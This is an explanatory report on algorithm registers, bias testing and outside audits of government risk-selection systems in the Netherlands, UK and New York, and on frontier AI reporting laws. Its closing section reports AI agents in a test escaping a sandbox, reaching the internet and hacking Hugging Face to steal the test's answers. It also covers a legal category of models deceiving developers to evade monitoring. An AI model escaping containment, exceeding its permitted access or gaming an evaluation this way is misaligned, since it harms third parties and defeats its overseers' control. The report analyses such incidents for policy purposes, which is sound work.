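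In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found the opposite bias.

The data scientists corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose applications had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This nearly closed the gap by nationality. In internal tests, the corrected model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

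The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Corrected model, in tests | Corrected model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch or non-Dutch | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Women or men | Women | Men, by 14% | Gap remained | Women, by 22% |

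The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying those that merited investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

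Some of the reversal could be chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 women and 8.2% of 800 men, so that it wrongly flagged women 22% more often. Even if the model treated women and men alike, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five.

The reporters also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a bias the city had never tested for, and that the correction for nationality had made it worse.

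The project team wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm turned out to be heavily biased. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

This is a clear case of an agency catching a failure through its own measurements before journalists published their story in June 2025. But others were watching the city's work. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. Lighthouse Reports had requested the code and data in January 2023, before the pilot, so officials knew that outsiders could check any claim of success.

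The register recorded none of this. The city submitted an entry in spring 2023 and last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after the cancellation. The entry, Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, has the status "Out of use", but its text still describes the pilot as under way and gives no results. In it, the city still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects applications better than staff do. The pilot had contradicted both claims. In the field for technical design, the city repeated these advantages instead of explaining the method. A reader could reasonably conclude that Amsterdam had dropped a fair and effective model for no reason.

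### The UK's Universal Credit advances model

UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that the DWP began using its model in 2021–22 to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, and that the National Audit Office (NAO) had warned early on about the risks.

Parts of the DWP's monitoring are better than what most agencies do. Officials who review a request see no risk score and are not told that the model referred it. The department also sends them a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so it can estimate how much fraud the model misses. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025, reports that the model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample.

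The DWP describes that sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which probably means that it draws the same percentage from each group. If half the sample came from each group, the model could never look more than twice as good as the sample, because at least half of the sample would be as risky as the requests the model flags.

To calculate the share of fraudulent requests that the model finds, a reader would have to multiply 2.9 by the share of all requests it flags, which the DWP does not publish. In the invented example, the model was 5.2 times as good as chance and flagged 5% of claims, so it found 26% of the wrong ones. If the DWP's model flags 2% of requests, it finds about 6% of the fraudulent ones.

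The assessment uses two ratios to compare a group with a comparison group. The first compares how likely the model was to refer a request to an official. The second compares how likely a referral was to be correct, meaning that the official refused the payment.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
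| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The oldest group, which had the high figure of 49, made up only 0.1% of the data, so the results for people aged 55 to 65 and for non-UK nationals matter more. The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and the share of correct referrals was about the same for both groups. The model was therefore also more than twice as likely to refer non-UK nationals wrongly. It was at least 2.8 times as likely to wrongly refer people aged 55 to 65 as people in the comparison group, because fewer of the older group's referrals were correct.

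The DWP calls a result "good" if both ratios move in the same direction, which is a weak test. The model referred couples slightly less often than single claimants, and their referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. Couples still pass the test because both ratios are lower for them. If 40% of single claimants' referrals were correct, fewer than 10% of couples' would be. The second ratio also depends on officials' judgement. If officials were too quick to refuse payments to a particular group, the model's referrals of that group would look more accurate than they were.

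The department admitted that for some ages the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It still saw only "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept the model running. It had some reason to think the harm was limited, since the median delay was one day for requests that the model referred and officials then approved. A one-day delay is far less serious than a demand to repay a year's childcare benefit, but the median doesn't show how long the longest delays were.

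British equality law protects nine characteristics, but the assessment covers only age. The DWP asks claimants about others, such as ethnicity, in an optional questionnaire, and it analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people answer. Too few of the claimants flagged by the model answered. According to Civil Service World, Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the department might have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

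### How the UK findings became public

The DWP knew about the disparities long before it published them. When it first told parliament about a fairness analysis, it did not release the results and said only that they raised no "immediate concerns". Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticised this as weak compliance with MPs' request for yearly reports on the effects on vulnerable claimants.

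The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then obtained an analysis from February 2024 under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly reported that the 11-page document found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The DWP had blacked out the details, so readers could not tell which age groups or nationalities fared worse. The DWP published these details in July 2025, 17 months after the analysis. The NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* concluded from them that the model over-referred non-UK nationals and people aged 45 and over, who were more likely to have to find extra evidence for their claims.

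*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, later drew on internal documents to report that fairness analyses of the advances model and several pilot tools found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and illness. It also says the DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

The model's entry in the British register, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, appeared on 16 December 2025, at least three and a half years after the department started using the model. The DWP withheld 17 fields, including how often it uses the model and what the training data was, saying the answers could help criminals. The entry links to the fairness assessment, but the DWP's summary of it mentions only "minimal concerns", so readers would learn about the disparities only by following the link.

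In a letter to MPs, the DWP put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. It did not tell reporters whether these savings covered the cost of the model. The department credits its other controls with preventing much more fraud. It estimates that fraud in advances fell from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 to between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, but these ranges overlap, and it infers them from wider statistics.

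In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that the DWP showed IMA staff classified information, which assured them that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That does not explain why the model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. The Dutch student grant algorithm did not use origin either, and its results were still skewed. The IMA was also reassured that the model had a register entry, although the DWP had withheld most of the entry's details about data. This is an example of the false assurance that critics of registers predicted.

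The DWP wrote to MPs on 10 July 2026 about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the Public Accounts Committee published the letter on 3 September (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what share were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister gave none of these figures, replying that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This may be literally true, since an official reviews each request first, but the DWP had itself published some of the relevant ratios a year earlier. In November the department was testing another model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to International Business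 Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### What Dutch agencies check

Drouen and colleagues surveyed 86 public service organisations and held group interviews with 11 for their study of Dutch risk selection, which the government sent to parliament in June 2026. Of the 50 organisations that answered whether they use risk selection tools, 22% said they did, 68% said they did not, and 10% did not know. Several of the interviewed organisations were still listing their tools and could not monitor any they had not yet found.

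All the interviewed organisations reviewed their tools periodically. Some only checked that the software worked, while others asked whether the tool still served its purpose or should be retired. Most had no procedure for ensuring that these reviews looked for discrimination. The technical staff who maintain a tool usually tested it for bias, but managers and policy staff less often considered its wider effects. The government's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, acknowledges that testing for bias "is not yet structurally secured" (in translation), although agencies have taken first steps.

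One organisation sensibly adds randomly chosen files to those its risk profile selects, even though this is expensive. Its staff explained that people who see only offenders start to believe that everyone offends. Another organisation aimed for a hit rate of no more than 50%, because it thought a higher rate would mean it was looking too narrowly at certain groups. This rule offers little protection, since in the invented example the hit rate was only 20% and one group still faced three times as many needless checks.

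The study is a rough guide, because many organisations did not respond and the researchers did not examine any of the tools. Organisations that test carefully may also have been more willing to talk, in which case careful testing is less common than the study suggests.

### Why agencies struggle to test for ethnic bias

Several organisations told the researchers that data protection law made bias testing difficult. EU law forbids organisations to process data about people's ethnic origin unless a specific exception applies. The ban protects people from the profiling that bias tests are supposed to detect, but because of it, agencies usually don't have the data for the regular tests that the Dutch data protection authority expects.

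Agencies without ethnicity data can test by nationality, which has less legal protection than ethnicity and which they often record, but this misses discrimination against citizens whose families came from abroad. They can also ask people to state their ethnicity voluntarily, but the DWP found that this leaves gaps. The Dutch interior ministry is still investigating when agencies may use ethnicity data for testing.

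A more promising solution is to let a statistics office do the comparison. In 2025 the Dutch government's economic research bureau, CPB, developed a tool called the Selectiviteitsscan with Statistics Netherlands and the benefits agency UWV. According to Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the tool links UWV's selections to data the statistics office already holds, such as migration background. UWV learns how the selection differs between groups without seeing anyone's origin. The tool can also measure bias in selections made by staff.

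This is much the same method that finally proved the bias in the student grant checks. If it were routine, a test might take weeks instead of months. CPB wants the whole government to have access to the tool, and the ministry is working out what that would require. In NPD's *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026), their response to the study, the public service organisations call risk selection essential to their work, which is also a good reason to fund testing it.

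### When a measurement leads to action

Monitoring catches only the failures that an agency decides to measure. The student grant agency knew its hit rate but never compared groups of students. Amsterdam compared men with women and Dutch with non-Dutch applicants, but missed the bias against parents. The usual measures would not have revealed the all-or-nothing rule that ruined Dutch parents, because an official who applied it to a small error would have counted the case as a hit.

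Even after a measurement reveals a problem, someone has to be willing to act on it. This was relatively easy in Amsterdam because Smart Check was only a pilot, caseworkers could take over again at once, and the team had known from the start that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. The politician who made the decision also expected to be blamed if the project continued.

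The DWP's model had been in everyday use for years, and the department has promised to save £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by 2030–31. The department also judged for itself whether the disparities were acceptable. It classes any ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as "notable", and the ratio for non-UK nationals was 2.27. But a notable result only obliges the DWP to consider what to do. According to the register entry, the DWP retrains the model if an assessment finds disparities, but the entry sets no deadline and does not require the department to stop using the model in the meantime.

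An agency could make action more likely by deciding before launch how large a gap would lead it to suspend the model and who would have to approve a restart. It could also commit to publishing the results on a fixed date, so that campaigners would not have to spend years requesting them.

Suspending a model helps people only if the alternative is better. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias in the human process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

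## What do outside audits find that registers and agencies do not?

Outside auditors find problems that agencies had not disclosed and that register entries rarely have a field for, such as missing tests, missing records and wrong settings. They can also demand evidence that an agency would prefer to withhold. But they examine only a few systems a year, and most auditors cannot order an agency to repair or stop a system.

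The Netherlands Court of Audit has published the best-documented series of such audits. Dutch law gives it access to ministries' records.

### How the Court of Audit tests an algorithm

In 2020 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked every ministry for its most important algorithms that predict something or determine what should be done, limited to those with a substantial effect on government actions or on decisions about people and businesses. The ministries listed 86, about a third of which took decisions automatically, according to the Court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021). Almost no ministry had a complete list of its own, and some told the Court that its audit was the first step towards a realistic picture.

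The Court's conclusions were fairly reassuring. It could examine every algorithm it had identified, so complexity did not stop an auditor with access. It also concluded that the only algorithms making decisions automatically were simple administrative ones, such as those that send confirmation letters. But the ministries had chosen which algorithms to report, and an audit that starts from an agency's own list can miss the same systems as a register. The biased student grant checks were running at the time, and apparently no auditor had warned about them.

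Nobody had yet developed specific tools for auditing algorithms, so the Court built the framework described earlier and tried it on three algorithms. For the risk behind each question, the auditors ask what could go wrong, check what the agency does about it, and rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. In its 2026 audits, the Court grouped these risks under four themes and put discrimination under privacy.

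| Theme | What the auditors test | What a Dutch register entry could show |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Purpose, performance targets, risk assessment, maintenance plans, monitoring | The purpose and a general account of how the agency manages risks |
| Data and model | Whether the algorithm does what it should, whether staff can explain it, data quality | A list of data and a description of the method |
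| Privacy | Who is responsible, the data protection assessment, tests for discrimination, information for the people affected | Whether the agency did an assessment |
| IT controls | Access rights, logs, software changes, back-ups | Usually nothing, because there is no field for them |

The other audit findings depend on IT controls. To test access rights, for example, an auditor can compare the people who can change an algorithm with those whose job requires it, then search the logs for changes that nobody approved. Without logs, the agency can't prove that the algorithm it runs today is the one it tested or described in the register.

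### Nine algorithms in 2022

The Court first used the framework on a larger scale in 2022, when it audited nine algorithms. Six failed to meet the basic requirements.

| Organisation | What the algorithm did | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents were likely | Failed | No check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checked whether a person was already registered under another name | Failed | Outsourced, with no agreement on who was responsible for what |
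| National Office for Identity Data | Assessed the quality of passport photos | Failed | Outsourced in the same way; the office could not verify the results itself |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helped decide which businesses got pandemic support | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Toeslagen | Helped award housing benefit | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assessed state pension applications | Failed | Weak IT controls |
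| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helped decide who was medically fit to drive | Passed | |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matched traffic fines to number plates | Passed | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checked whether benefit payments were in order | Passed | |

The Netherlands Court of Audit reported that six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The passport photo system could have led to discrimination if it judged some faces less accurately than others, and the office that relied on it had no way to check whether it did. That office had also not assessed the consequences for data protection.

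The state secretary for digitalisation responded quickly to the audit, promising to work with the organisations on the shortcomings and to inform parliament before the summer. But the Court was worried by the replies from the police and the migration service, which seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions. The Court could only ask the responsible minister to intervene.

There is less evidence of what the organisations fixed after the audit. The police register page now lists a neighbourhood crime forecast as out of use and as having a human rights assessment. This appears to be the system the Court criticised. The police last changed the entry in December 2025, more than three years after the audit, and may have stopped using the system for other reasons.

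Repairs are easier to track for another Toeslagen algorithm, which selects parents for personal guidance. The Court criticised it in May 2025. A year later, Toeslagen had a plan to improve its IT and meet the privacy requirements, but the work was unfinished and the Court expected it to need attention for years.

Stopping an algorithm can also have drawbacks. The Social Insurance Bank had switched off a different algorithm, which assessed applications for personal care budgets. The Court pointed out that the bank's staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

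### A police system that flags vehicles

In May 2026 the Court published an audit of iTrechter, which the Dutch police use to search sensor data for suspicious behaviour. Roadside cameras read the number plate of every passing vehicle. iTrechter compares the data with profiles, each based on a kind of criminal behaviour, and a match produces a "hit". Officers then decide from experience which hits to follow up. They must also observe other suspicious behaviour before they can use their powers.

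The Court's auditors examined how a team that patrols the motorways uses the system. They tested 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)*, 2026). A public prosecutor must approve each profile in advance, and no profile may run for more than a year. The team often discusses the profiles with the people who build them and corrects mistakes quickly.

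But the auditors also found serious gaps:

- The police had not done the data protection assessment that the law requires for processing personal data on this scale.
- They had taken no measures against indirect discrimination.
- The motorway team did not record what its hits led to.
- The software was so old that iTrechter could fail beyond repair. The police had been planning to replace it for five years.

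Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral criterion affects one group more than others. For example, a hypothetical profile based on frequent border crossings would also flag people who visit family abroad. The police try to tighten a profile if they notice that it flags such a group, but this is difficult to notice without records. The missing records also prevent anyone from calculating how many hits officers followed up, or how many of those stops found a crime. Other police teams did track this, so the gap was avoidable.

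Members of parliament asked the Court for details and received answers within three weeks of publication, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). For about half of the profiles examined, the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data. They also could not always demonstrate that the system was secure, partly because the software was so old that they could not show it followed normal security principles.

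The register would have been little help to anyone looking for these problems. In early May 2026, two weeks before the audit came out, Algorithm Register's *Police* listed 15 systems, none recognisable as iTrechter. The police may have left it out to protect criminal investigations. In July 2025 the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025) explained that publication can harm such investigations in exceptional cases, and that organisations then keep an internal record.

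Keeping the profiles secret is reasonable, but it doesn't require hiding the whole system. The tax authority also uses cameras to look for selected number plates, and it has published an entry for the algorithm that selects them, *Risk selection of posts with licence plate data*, in the Algorithm Register.

Even if iTrechter had been in the register, its entry might not have attracted attention. The impact assessment field in an accurate entry would have been blank, but it was also blank for three other police systems that were in use and rated high-risk or impactful, and for the tax authority's number-plate algorithm.

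### A customs algorithm that was in the register

The Court's other algorithm audit of May 2026 concerned customs checks on strategic goods, which are military goods and civilian goods with a possible military use. Customs uses thousands of risk profiles to choose which shipments to inspect, and hundreds of them cover strategic goods. They are fairly simple rules that do not learn from data and can be based on, for example, the type of goods and the countries of the sender and recipient.

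This system appears to be in the Algorithm Register. The entry names its legal basis, which many entries omit, and lists the data it takes from customs declarations. But the link labelled as the EU's customs code leads to the EU's regulation on dual-use goods instead. Customs also presents the hundreds of profiles to the public as a single algorithm, so you can't tell much about how many selection rules an agency uses by counting register entries.

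The auditors looked at a few of the profiles and found that customs could not show that they worked, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026). Some had produced one hit or none in all of 2024. Another was set up wrongly, which caused all but one of its hits, and inspectors found nothing in the remaining case. One profile produced 31 hits, and customs told the auditors that some were justified.

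Customs had a procedure that should have revealed this. Staff were supposed to evaluate each profile using what inspectors found, but the evaluations the auditors saw mainly counted hits and inspections, so they could not show whether a profile was useful.

The auditors tested 50 risks in all, and customs met none of the standards for IT controls. An unauthorised person might have been able to change a profile without being traced. The Court rated the privacy risk lower than for other selection algorithms, because the profiles target goods and mostly use company data. But customs did not know how many of the businesses it checked were sole traders, whose company data can count as personal data.

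These audits mainly test whether an agency has the right safeguards. The Court did not measure which drivers iTrechter flagged or how many shipments the customs profiles missed. It could therefore show that the police did not know whether their system discriminated, but it could not determine this itself.

### Audits in New York and Britain

Auditors can test an agency's claims more directly if the agency has recorded outcomes. New York City's police use ShotSpotter, a system of microphones and software that detects possible gunfire and sends officers to the scene. Its contract set a target of detecting 90% of shootings, and the system met that target in almost all boroughs. In June 2024 the city's comptroller published an audit that also counted false alarms. In the months it sampled, officers confirmed a shooting after only 8% to 20% of alerts. In June 2023 they confirmed shootings for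 122 of 940 alerts.

Some of the other 818 alerts may have been real gunfire that left no evidence, so the audit probably understates the system's accuracy. But the contract's target was a poor measure on its own, because a system that sent an alert for every loud bang would miss very few shootings but waste a lot of police time.

Auditors have also tested whether an agency enforces a law on algorithms. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department enforcing this law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

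The department mostly relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, operators sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place. The low number of complaints therefore did not show that employers were obeying the law. Dutch officials could make the same mistake if they took a lack of questions about register entries as evidence that the entries were sound.

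An outside inquiry can also miss a problem if it relies on what agencies and suppliers tell it. In January 2023 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported on algorithms in the welfare system. It had consulted suppliers, 11 councils and the DWP, and found no evidence that the technology harmed claimants. A year later the DWP's own analysis found disparities in its model for Universal Credit advances. The regulator may have been right that there was no evidence in 2023, but this was partly because nobody had yet published a disparity test.

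### The Dutch algorithm supervisor and local auditors

Since January 2023, the Dutch data protection authority has had a separate unit that coordinates the supervision of algorithms. According to Tweede Kamer records, the government sent parliament its plan for the supervisor on 22 December 2022, a day after a letter on the progress of the new register. The unit collects signs of risk from different sectors, helps other regulators agree on how to apply the rules, and publishes regular reports on the risks of AI and algorithms.

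It coordinates more than it inspects, and it received no new powers over algorithms in general. The authority can demand information and impose fines under data protection law, as it did in the childcare benefits scandal, but that law covers only personal data. The authority would not be able to examine most of the customs profiles' data, while the Court of Audit could examine the whole system.

The unit's budget is also small for its task. The government planned €1 million for 2023, rising to €3.6 million by 2026. The 2026 figure is about €7,000 for each of the 513 organisations that had joined the register by June 2026, and the unit must also watch the private sector. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination, warns that profiling is spreading in ways that are hard to oversee and that legislation and supervision are falling behind.

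The shortage is probably worst in local government. The Court of Audit's reports on ministries do not cover how municipalities use algorithms. Each municipality must have its own audit office, and Rotterdam's was capable enough to warn about the city's welfare fraud model in 2021. But in a small municipality the office often consists of a few part-time members. They can do only a few studies a year, on subjects from road maintenance to youth care, and are unlikely to have a data scientist.

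Campaign groups do some outside audits. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), written for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, examines how the ten largest Dutch municipalities follow data protection law when they use algorithms. Bagchi's sources included public documents and the national register, so the register was of some use to an outside examiner. The study did not cover the other 332 municipalities, and a campaign group has no right to inspect a model or question the staff who use it.

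Local audit offices could get more from their budgets by working together. One joint audit could test a supplier's program for all the municipalities that use it. Each office would then need to check only the local settings and how its municipality's officials use the program's results.

### Depth, reach and power

| | Dutch register | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The agency's own description | Documents, settings, logs and interviews, and sometimes outcomes |
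| Systems reached | 1,450 entries by June 2026 | 15 in the Court's audits described here, over about five years |
| Delay | An entry can appear before launch, but often comes years later | Usually years after launch |
| Cost | Some staff time for each entry | Months of work by specialists |
| Power | Cannot compel an agency to register or correct anything | The Court can demand information but not repairs; the data protection authority can also impose fines |

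Audits cover far fewer systems than the register does. At three algorithms a year, the Court would need more than 480 years to audit every system now in the register, so an agency with a careless entry has little reason to expect an audit. Even if the Court audited only the 150 riskiest systems, each would have a 2% chance of an audit in a given year.

Outside audits can come late. iTrechter had been in use for at least five years before the Court reported on it, so the audit did not help any driver whom the police wrongly stopped in the meantime. In principle a register can warn people earlier, but only if the agency recognises the problem itself and publishes on time.

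The Court's limited power matters less because it reports to parliament, which can press a minister to act. The Court can also lodge a formal objection to how a ministry is run. In 2026 it considered one against the justice ministry over slow criminal cases, though not over iTrechter. Even so, an agency can accept every finding and still take years to act, as the police have with their plan to replace iTrechter.

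### How a register could help an auditor choose

With so few audits, the choice of systems to audit matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government uses 1,000 algorithms, 50 of them with serious faults, and that auditors can examine ten. If they choose at random, they have about a 40% chance of including at least one faulty system. Now suppose they can use a register to identify the 200 risk-selection algorithms, which include 40 of the 50 faulty ones. If they choose ten at random from that group, they have about a 90% chance of including at least one faulty system, and would include two on average.

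Some details in a register entry could further narrow the choice of which systems to audit. A blank impact assessment for a high-risk system is a reason to look closer, as is a risk rating much lower than other agencies give to similar tools. An entry that an agency has not updated for years may describe a system that nobody maintains. None of these proves a fault, but each gives an auditor enough reason to ask for the files.

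Auditors who rely on a register alone can also miss systems. An auditor choosing from the police entries in May 2026, for example, would have missed iTrechter. Auditors therefore also need sources such as contracts, complaints and court cases. If they always pick the systems that look riskiest, they cannot estimate how common faults are in general, so it would be worth choosing a few at random each year.

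Audits could also improve registers. The Dutch schema has no field for the results of an outside audit, so customs does not have to disclose in its entry that the Court found a wrongly set profile and no adequate IT controls. Requiring a link to the audit would take almost no work and would give readers at least one assessment that the agency did not write itself.

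## What registries and reporting duties exist for frontier AI?

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, must file information with authorities in the EU, California and China, and in New York from 1 January 2027. The public sees little of this information, and most filings describe companies or models rather than where people use the models. California's incident-reporting duty has already failed to cover a case in which AI agents escaped a test and hacked another company.

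### Models and deployments

A model is a trained program, and a deployment is one organisation's use of it for a particular purpose, such as a benefits office using a chatbot to answer claimants. One model can have thousands of deployments, so a list of models is much shorter and easier to compile than a list of deployments.

Suppose researchers find that a popular model gives wrong advice about disability benefits. The government could identify the developer from a list of models, but it would need a list of deployments to find out which agencies use the model and whose claimants may have received the advice. The government registers described so far list deployments. For example, the US Department of Energy's inventory entry for Copilot covers the department's use of the assistant.

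The word "deploy" can cause confusion, because in the laws of California and New York it means making a model available to a third party. A company that releases a new model there has to publish a report on it, but neither the company nor its customers have to list who uses the model.

| | EU | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2022 for algorithms and 2023 for generative AI |
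| Threshold | 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the Commission | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people |
| What the developer registers | Each model | Nothing, but it publishes a report on each model | The company | Each algorithm or service |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No fixed number of days in these rules |
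| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) under the algorithm rules |
| What the public can see | A list of models, once the Commission publishes it | Company documents; yearly incident summary from 2027 | Company documents and a list of companies; yearly incident summary from 2028 | Lists of algorithms and services |

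### The EU's list of models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, for example because they make it easier to develop biological weapons.

The Act presumes such a risk once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. Engineers estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of word fragments it learns from, and by six. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion word fragments takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer would have to notify the EU, but the model would be well below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York.

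Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles, sets out the duty to notify the Commission. The developer must do so within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The Commission can also fill gaps in its list by designating a model that nobody has reported. The Dutch interior ministry has no such way to fill gaps in the algorithm register.

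*Article 52* of the Act requires the European Commission to publish the list and keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no date for the first edition, and the Commission does not appear to have published one yet.

Even a complete list would show little about how people adapt and use these models. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Commission's guidelines give only indicative criteria for when a modified model counts as a new one, such as whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used for the original. If 1,000 companies each made small changes to the same model, the list would probably still have one entry.

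According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, developers of listed models must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The delay to the EU's rules for high-risk systems did not change the dates for these models. The separate database for high-risk systems will cover some deployments, mainly by public bodies.

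### What California collects

California has no list of frontier models. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, developers publish documents on their own websites and send other information to the state in confidence.

The largest developers have to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller companies that pass the computing threshold publish a simpler report, with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Anyone who wants a list of covered models has to compile it from the companies' websites.

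California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports through the portal described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers use the same portal to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Both the reports and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The summaries are the closest the law comes to requiring reports on deployments, but they cover only the developer's own use.

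According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments to the bill took the internal-use assessments out of public view, limited some kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the law covers a particular model, because normally only the developer knows how much computing power it used. The legislature seems to have seen this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by 1 January 2027, preferably ones that people outside the company can verify.

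### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. Agents built on two of the models, one of them unreleased, found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

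Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worked through whether OpenAI had to report this. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
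3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Because nobody was hurt, only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought its conditions about the test were arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment. They were less sure about deception, because it was not yet known whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet.

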